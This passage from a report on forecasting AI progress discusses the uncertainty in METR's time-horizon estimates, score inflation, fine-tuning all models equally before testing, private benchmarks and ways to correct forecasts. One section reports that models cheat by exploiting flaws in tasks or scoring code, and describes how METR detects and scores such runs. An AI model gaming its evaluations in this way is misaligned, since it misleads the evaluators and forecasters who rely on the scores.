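Human task times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are probably overestimated, for the same reason as the top score on a leaderboard. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that Opus 4.6's true horizon could be 25 to 40% lower than the estimate, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

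The next table converts these effects into months of progress at a four-month doubling time. They overlap, so they cannot simply be added up.

| Choice or source of error | Effect on a recent 50% horizon | Months of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the curve fitting | up to 20% lower | 1.3 |
| Other reasonable curves | up to 35% lower | 2.5 |
| Allowing for noisy task lengths | 25 to 40% lower | 1.7 to 2.9 |
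| Leaving out public tasks (Opus 4.6) | 40% lower | 3 |
| Which tasks the suite contains | often a factor of two either way | 4 either way |

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside re-analysis from November 2026, also found that the horizons are less certain than their growth rate. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. This makes sense because multiplying every task length by the same number shifts the line on the logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

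ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger professionals for the harder tasks. If it had, the measured completion times for those tasks would be too short relative to those for the easy ones, and the true time horizon would be growing faster than METR's trend.

### Cheating and the shortage of long tasks

How METR scores cheating can matter far more than the corrections in the table. A model cheats when it exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring code instead of doing the intended work. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people review those runs before deciding whether to change the score.

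In June 2026 METR published three possible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ only in how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated, and METR calls none of them robust. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings, or 18 months of growth at the trend rate.

No scoring rule fully solves the problem of runs in which the model cheats. If every cheating run counts as a failure, the model gets no credit for tasks it could have solved without cheating. Counting these runs as successes gives it credit for work it did not do. Leaving them out removes evidence mainly from the tasks that are easiest to cheat on, which may differ from the others in difficulty.

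The three results are so far apart because METR's suite has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for only five of those 31. None is longer than 30 hours. If a model passes more than half of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond them, at a point that depends mostly on the curve's assumed shape. A horizon of 270 hours is at least nine times as long as any task in the suite.

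In May 2026, METR published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and added a warning that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Its February progress report (METR, 2026) had already called the suite nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which spans more than 14 months of the trend.

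Even so, an imprecise estimate can be evidence against a forecast. In January, before she joined METR, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. Weeks later, Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours. She did not take the estimate literally, but concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

Critics have asked why METR did not use more tasks. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (HCAST is the largest of the suite's three task collections), one of METR's authors wrote that time horizons are easy to interpret but use data inefficiently, and that the team had made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. That was reasonable when the best models were near the middle of the suite's range. A main author of the method wrote in a January 2026 note on its limitations (METR, 2026)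 that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

### Whether each doubling is an equal step

A straight line on the chart suggests steady progress only if each doubling of task length is about equally hard for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this with results from 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. Fithian fitted a flexible curve instead of assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

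The flat stretch could make progress since 2023 look too fast, because GPT-4 was at about 4 minutes in March 2023 and later models crossed nearly all of the stretch. But it does not explain the more recent pace. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts OpenAI's o1 at 40 minutes in December 2024 and Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in February 2026. Both are above the flat stretch, and they imply a doubling about every 3.4 months. If Opus 4.6 were really at 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time would be 4.7 months. Lee concludes that nobody can yet tell whether the latest acceleration is real or a statistical artifact.

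### Benchmark tasks and everyday research

Even a precise time horizon on METR's tasks could be a poor guide to real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon, the length of tasks on which models succeed 80% of the time, with data on how staff use AI at Google and OpenAI. It finds a horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and, after some adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that convert capability-index scores into METR-style horizons are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

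METR's method accounts for part of the gap. Its human times are for someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even if experts were ten times faster, the benchmark estimates would still be three to four times too long. METR also says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that models do worse when tasks are messier and when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

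For forecasters, Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, which would be a slope error. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check. From March to October 2026, agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's curve to these pairs of numbers, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, gives:

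| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 18 months |

On these figures, Naam is right that the 80% horizon grew slowly, but the 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's recent trend. The two grew at different rates because success rates rose more on the longer tasks, which made the curve of success rate against task length shallower. The calculation is fragile, because it fits each curve to only two points and extends it to much shorter tasks. Researchers may also have given agents different kinds of work in October than in March.

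METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

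Adding longer tasks should make the highest estimates depend less on the assumed shape of the curve, provided METR has reliable human completion times for those tasks. It also changes the mix of tasks again, and the previous change shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth.

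## How scores and forecasts can be corrected

Xu and colleagues' bootstrap reduces the effect of luck on a leaderboard, but not the gain from training towards the test. To reduce that gain, evaluators can prepare all models equally, write new questions or keep questions secret. They can also repair faulty questions. Some inflation will remain whatever they do, so forecasters have to allow for it separately.

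### Equal preparation before testing

Evaluators can fine-tune every model on the same task data before testing and ranking them, which evens out differences in preparation that they can't undo. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used this method to show that newer models' lead at equal compute came mostly from preparation. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) tested whether the method also makes model rankings more consistent across benchmarks.

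They took 61 open models from six families and 24 benchmarks that came with at least 1,000 training examples. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on the training examples at three different learning rates, kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions, and then ran the test. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. To compare the rankings from two benchmarks, they used Kendall's τ:

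τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

The average τ was 0.52 without the fine-tuning and 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked an average of 24% of model pairs in opposite orders before the fine-tuning and 12% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the mathematics benchmarks MathQA and GSM8K, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

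Fine-tuning could have imposed the new ranking, so better agreement does not prove that the ranking is right. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in training. Among base models, the ranking on this measure before any fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings afterwards (τ = 0.78), so the order seems to reflect something the base models already had. The agreement was weaker for models that developers had tuned to follow instructions (τ = 0.51).

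The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any sensible test will place the largest above the smallest. An average over all pairs is therefore weak evidence about closely matched models at the top. The researchers also left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning had odd results, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, so the method would probably work less well on a randomly chosen benchmark.

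Testing after equal preparation estimates what a model could do once someone adapts it to a task, which Zhang and colleagues call its potential. Someone who plans to use the model without adapting it still needs the ordinary score.

The choice of training data can change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, researchers fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16% with the collection. They propose a method that needs no training set:

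1. Reward the model for solving a single example with a known answer, so that it learns the format.
2. Have it answer each benchmark question repeatedly, and reward the answers that match its own most common answer.

Changing the single example moved the MATH500 score by less than 1%. The second step trains the model on the test questions, though without the correct answers. To see whether this inflated the scores, the researchers trained models on half of the questions and compared their scores on the two halves, which were nearly the same. The method works less well with poor models, because a model whose most common answer is wrong gets rewarded for that answer.

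### How equal preparation changes incentives

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, argue that equal preparation would also give developers less reason to train towards a test. They model a leaderboard as a game in which the organiser first announces how much fine-tuning every model will receive. Each developer then decides how much extra training to do for the benchmark, and its payoff is

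payoff = reward for its rank − cost of its extra training

In an equilibrium, no developer would gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose that Heron is slightly better than Kestrel, that first place is worth 100 more than second, and that Kestrel could overtake Heron with extra training that costs 10. If neither developer does any extra training, Kestrel's developer would gain by spending the 10. Heron's developer can then retake first place by training more. Each keeps outspending the other until Kestrel's developer would have to spend more than 100 to take the lead, and it gives up. Heron's developer can then save money by training less, and the contest starts again.

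Chen and colleagues prove that the game has no equilibrium whenever a model can overtake the one above it for less than the higher rank is worth. They think this is generally true of current benchmarks. When an equilibrium does exist, nobody does extra training and the ranking follows capability.

If all the models are fine-tuned on a benchmark's task first, one model needs more extra training to overtake another, because practice brings diminishing returns. The researchers fine-tuned five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, and fitted a curve to each model's progress. They estimated that 18 extra training steps would be enough to change a rank without common fine-tuning, but that it would take at least 384,668 after all the models had trained for 3,000 steps. The larger figure is very uncertain because the measured curves end at about 3,000 steps and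 the researchers extended them more than a hundredfold.

They also calculate how much common fine-tuning would remove the incentive. If a higher rank is worth 1,000 units of training, giving every model about 4 units of this fine-tuning would deter even the developer with the most to gain from overtaking another model. This result relies on an estimate that the weaker model in that pair benefits from practice at only a third of the stronger one's rate. If both benefited at the same rate, the formula would require about 73 units.

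The proof assumes that extra training gets no cheaper and no more effective as a developer does more of it, and that catching up gets no easier for a weaker model at higher scores. It also assumes that developers know one another's true capability and that scores contain no noise. Noise could weaken the result, since a developer with a lucky score might take first place without any extra training. Chen and colleagues suggest adding noisy evaluations and uncertainty about competitors to their theoretical model next.

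Closed models are the main obstacle to using the method. Some commercial providers do not easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models, and Zhang and colleagues blame them for this. Many newer benchmarks also lack training data, and fine-tuning every model makes testing more expensive. None of the 61 models in their study had more than 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest models. For now, evaluators can use equal preparation to correct trends in open models, but not the frontier trend that most forecasters extend.

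### Fresh and private questions

Evaluators can check any model, open or closed, for memorization by testing it on new questions. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites a case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. A difference this large is very unlikely to be luck, but it could arise without memorization if the recent problems were harder.

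Some organisations keep their benchmark questions private because questions do not stay fresh once published. Truong and colleagues recommend hiding a benchmark's content (the questions and answers) while publishing its design, including what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. The SAT, an American university admissions test, works this way. Its organisers keep current questions secret but publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

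Test questions are harder to keep secret when testing AI models than when testing students, who forget most of a test and can pass on only a few questions. When an evaluator tests a closed model through its developer's servers, the developer receives the full text of every question and may record it. The developer could then train its next model on the same questions.

Sarma and colleagues suggest benchmarks that add new questions every month, tests that generate questions as they run, and hidden question sets with strict limits on access. They want organisations outside the leading laboratories to run these tests. Replacing questions often protects against memorisation but makes scores from different months harder to compare, unless some questions or models stay the same.

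Forecasters can measure whether score inflation is growing by running each new model on a public set and a private set of similar questions, then plotting the difference between the two scores against the model's release date. If the difference grows by 2 points a year, memorization or narrow practice on the public set may be adding about that much to the public trend. The two sets need not be equally hard, because only the change in the difference matters, but the comparison becomes unreliable near the maximum score. It also misses inflation that affects both sets, such as inflation from practice on the same type of task.

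### Who keeps the questions

A private test requires outsiders to trust whoever runs it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) describes a conflict of interest at companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank those developers' models. Scale AI, for example, listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while evaluating their models. Such a company could design its tests around its customers' strengths, and outsiders could not inspect the questions. Bansal and Maini say they do not see this effect in Scale AI's current rankings.

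Bias can arise even if the company acts in good faith, because the experts who write training answers may also judge the finished models. Bansal and Maini simulated this using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of human experts. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the same Mistral model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then each compared the two copies' responses to 805 requests.

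| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1% | 60.9% |

The copy trained on GPT-4o's answers led by 7 points on a chess-style rating scale with one judge and trailed by 81 with the other. Human experts may show more or less of this bias than AI models. The problem is smaller on mathematics or programming tests that a program can mark, although the company still chooses the questions.

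Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators disclose their financial ties and that different organisations handle training and evaluation. If such conflicts of interest biased scores by a constant amount, they would mislead a buyer more than a forecaster, because the slope of the capability trend would not change.

### Do private tests last longer?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found no sign that hiding test data prevents saturation. They studied 60 benchmarks, 52 with public test data and 8 with private data, and measured saturation with the index

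S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. S approaches 1 when the top five models are nearly tied. S was at least 0.7 for 29 of the benchmarks, and its distribution was similar for public and private ones.

Secrecy may still prevent inflated scores despite this finding, because the index, S, measures whether a benchmark can still separate the leading models. A private test will saturate when several models become good at its tasks, even if none of their scores are inflated. S can also be low for a leaked test if some developers inflate their scores more than others, which spreads the models out. Eight private benchmarks are also too few to rule out a moderate difference.

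The index depends heavily on how it accounts for test size. Akhtar and colleagues treat a benchmark with n questions as if it had only √n, to stop test size from dominating the result. Suppose the best model scores 80% on a 500-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 76%. Their formula gives an S of 0.90, which they classify as very high saturation. Using all 500 questions in the standard error would give an S of 0.10, which falls in their low category.

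They also found that larger benchmarks tended to be less saturated, and that expert-written benchmarks resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. These findings support asking experts to write more questions, whether or not the questions stay private.

### Relinking a repaired benchmark

Correcting a benchmark makes its new scores more accurate, but they can't be compared directly with the old ones. In June 2026, Epoch corrected FrontierMath, changing 12 Tier 4 problems, removing 7 and leaving 31 as they were. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% before the correction, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% after it.

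By a rough calculation, the repair could account for anything from 4 to 32 of the 45 points between the two models' scores. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% amounts to 18 of the 48 private problems. If it received no credit for any faulty problem, all 18 are among the 31 unchanged ones. It would then score 18 out of 43, or 42%, on the new set if it failed all 12 corrected problems, and 30 out of 43, or 70%, if it solved them all.

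Running the old model on the repaired set would largely separate the effect of the repair from the difference between the models. Suppose GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the repaired set in the same harness as GPT-5.6 Sol. The repair would then account for 12 points of the increase, and the difference between the models would account for the other 33. Evaluators should rerun several old models of different strengths, because a stronger model has more to gain when a hard problem becomes solvable. They should do this soon after the repair, before developers withdraw the old models.

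If an old model is no longer available, evaluators can regrade its stored answers to problems where only the answer key was wrong, but problems whose wording changed need a new attempt. They can also compare all models on just the 31 unchanged problems. This keeps the test constant but makes the scores noisier, since a score near 50% on 31 problems has a standard error of 9 points.

### From corrected scores to a corrected forecast

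Better scores will still contain some inflation, and a forecaster can deal with it in five steps:

1. State whether the forecast is about a score or a capability.
2. For a capability, subtract a bias term and give a range for it.
3. Resample whole benchmarks and developers to estimate the remaining uncertainty.
4. Test the method from several past dates.
5. Compare the forecast with outcomes that nobody trains towards.

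The first step determines whether to correct for inflation at all, since subtracting it would make a score forecast worse.

The exact target of a forecast can matter more than any correction. Sarma and colleagues cite an expert survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour.

For a capability forecast, the bias term has two parts. The level error b is the inflation in today's scores, and the drift d is the amount by which it grows each year. If the index stands at I today and rises by r a year, the corrected capability after t years is

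capability = I + rt − b − dt

Forecasters cannot estimate b or d from the fitted trend, because it contains only their sum with capability. They need other evidence, such as the difference between scores on public and private tests or the effect of giving open models equal preparation. If the evidence is weak, the range of estimates should include zero. It may also need to include negative drift, since inflation could shrink if developers cleaned their training data more carefully.

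Resampling then shows how much the trend depends on particular sources. Drawing individual scores at random would treat them all as separate pieces of evidence, although a leaked benchmark can inflate every score on it at once. Suppose there are 38 benchmarks with 35 scores each. Every score has an independent error of 4 points, and each benchmark has a further error of 4 points that all its scores share. The standard error of the overall average is then

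√(4²/38 + 4²/1,330) = 0.66 points

Treating all 1,330 scores as independent would give an estimate of 0.16 points, about a quarter of the true figure. Resampling whole benchmarks gives roughly the right figure because it keeps the shared errors together.

The same reasoning applies to developers. GPT-4, o1, o3 and GPT-5 all came from OpenAI, so one company's habits could affect much of the frontier trend. A forecaster can draw developers at random, keep all the models from each one drawn, and fit the trend again. The resulting range will be rough because there are only a handful of leading companies. Resampling can't detect inflation that affects every benchmark and developer equally, so the bias term is a separate step.

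### An illustration with assumed errors

The next example applies the bias term to the trend in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year. The corrections are assumptions, chosen to show the calculation. The level error is 0.12 units, the gap the study found between benchmarks that laboratories report and those they do not, though that gap was not statistically significant. The drift is 0.06 units a year, which is how fast inflation would have grown if it had gone steadily from zero to 0.12 units over two years.

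After three years, the correction removes 0.12 + 3 × 0.06 = 0.30 units of capability. Under the study's formula for converting capability into time horizons, this shortens the horizon to about a third of its uncorrected length (exp(−3.69 × 0.30) ≈ 0.33).

The correction also delays the forecast date for reaching a fixed threshold. The uncorrected trend would reach a threshold 1.65 units away in three years. The corrected trend starts 0.12 units lower and rises by 0.49 units a year, so it would take (1.65 + 0.12)/0.49 = 3.6 years, about seven months longer.

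| Level error removed | Drift removed, per year | Capability after three years | Time horizon, compared with no correction | Threshold date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | unchanged | 100% | unchanged |
| 0.12 | −0.06 | 0.06 higher | 125% | 1 month earlier |
| 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 lower | 64% | 3 months later |
| 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.30 lower | 33% | 7 months later |
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.48 lower | 17% | 13 months later |

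The drift soon matters more than the level error. If the threshold were six years away instead of three, the assumed correction would make the forecast date about a year later.

These changes are modest compared with the uncertainty already in the trend. At 0.45 units a year, the bottom of the study's 95% confidence interval, capability after three years would also be 0.30 units below the central estimate. Ho and colleagues convert their forecast for October 2028 into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The assumed correction would reduce the 17 weeks to between 5 and 6, still inside that interval. But the interval includes no separate allowance for inflation, so a forecaster should widen it as well as move the central estimate.

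The effect on time horizons may also be smaller than the table shows. If all the models used to fit the conversion formula had the same level error, the formula already accounts for it, and only the 0.18 units of later drift should count. The horizon would then be about half as long, rather than a third as long.

### Testing the method on the past

A backtest shows whether a forecasting method would have worked in the past. Ho and colleagues backtested their method from the start of September 2024 and found that it would have slightly underestimated progress over the next year. They chose that date because reasoning models were just arriving, and they describe the choice as in some sense "maximally pessimistic". Every model that set a new record after that date was a reasoning model.

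Testing a forecasting method from a single start date cannot show how it usually performs, and a date chosen with hindsight can make it look poor or excellent. If progress sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024, as Ho and colleagues' best fit suggests, a forecaster who extended the earlier rate from that month would have been 0.34 units too low after a year, or about six months behind at the new pace. A forecaster who started a year earlier could have predicted the next twelve months almost exactly.

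The forecaster should repeat the test from regular dates, such as every quarter, and report all the errors. Each test should use only scores published by its starting date. An index re-estimates old models' scores when new benchmarks are added, so using today's estimates for 2024 would let later information into the forecast.

Even this gives little evidence about long forecasts. The main trend starts in 2023 and covers less than four years, so fitting the first line to a year of data leaves too little for even one three-year test. The remaining data allow two or three one-year tests that do not overlap, and the quarterly tests between them share most of their data.

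### The record so far

Besides the September 2024 backtest, two other forecasts have missed, in opposite directions. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert on its 2026 panel had predicted slower progress on benchmarks than occurred. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred.

The errors in these forecasts cannot be assumed to cancel out on average, because the forecasts concern different quantities over different periods, and a single development can affect several of them. For example, a forecaster who did not foresee reasoning models in 2024 would have underestimated scores on many benchmarks at once. Sarma and colleagues say that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check how well calibrated forecasters are. They also call for organisations with no stake in the result to test influential models.

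A longer record of accurate score forecasts would not validate a capability forecast, because growing inflation can keep scores on the predicted line. In the illustration, the rise of 0.55 units a year could be all capability, or 0.49 units of capability and 0.06 of added inflation. Both explanations predict the same scores, so someone who considers them equally likely today should still do so after ten correct score forecasts.

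A failed score forecast shows that something changed, but it does not identify what. If scores rise more slowly than expected, capability growth may have slowed, or developers may be gaining less from training towards the tests. To tell these apart, forecasters need a measure that score inflation does not affect.

### Outcomes nobody trains towards

The amount of useful software that people finish and release is one such measure. AI developers train models to pass programming tests, but they cannot directly train a model to increase the number of products other companies release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% and releases by 30%.

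It is tempting to read the difference as inflation, with models that look productive but achieve much less. But coding activity is not a benchmark score, and the gap could arise even if the models' work were as good as it looks. Writing code is only part of producing a release. People also have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and approve it. If coding takes up a share w of the work and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else stays the same, total output is multiplied by

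1 / (1 − w + w/2.8)

This equals 1.3 when w is 0.36. If coding was a little over a third of the work, a 180% increase in coding speed would produce the 30% increase in releases with no loss of quality.

Other explanations are plausible. Programmers may save their work in smaller pieces or try more ideas that they later abandon, so activity would rise faster than useful output. Each release may contain more than before. Releases may come months after the coding. AI-written code may need more correction, which would be a real weakness in the models. 180% is also the top of a range, so comparing it with 30% may exaggerate the gap.

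Measuring the gap repeatedly would help a forecaster more than measuring it once. If each additional point on a capability index brought a smaller increase in releases every year, growing score inflation would be one possible cause. Wider use of AI could hide this decline, because releases would rise as more teams adopted it, even if the models stayed the same. Forecasters could reduce this problem by following a fixed group of teams that already used AI heavily at the start and comparing their output each year with the index scores of the models they used.
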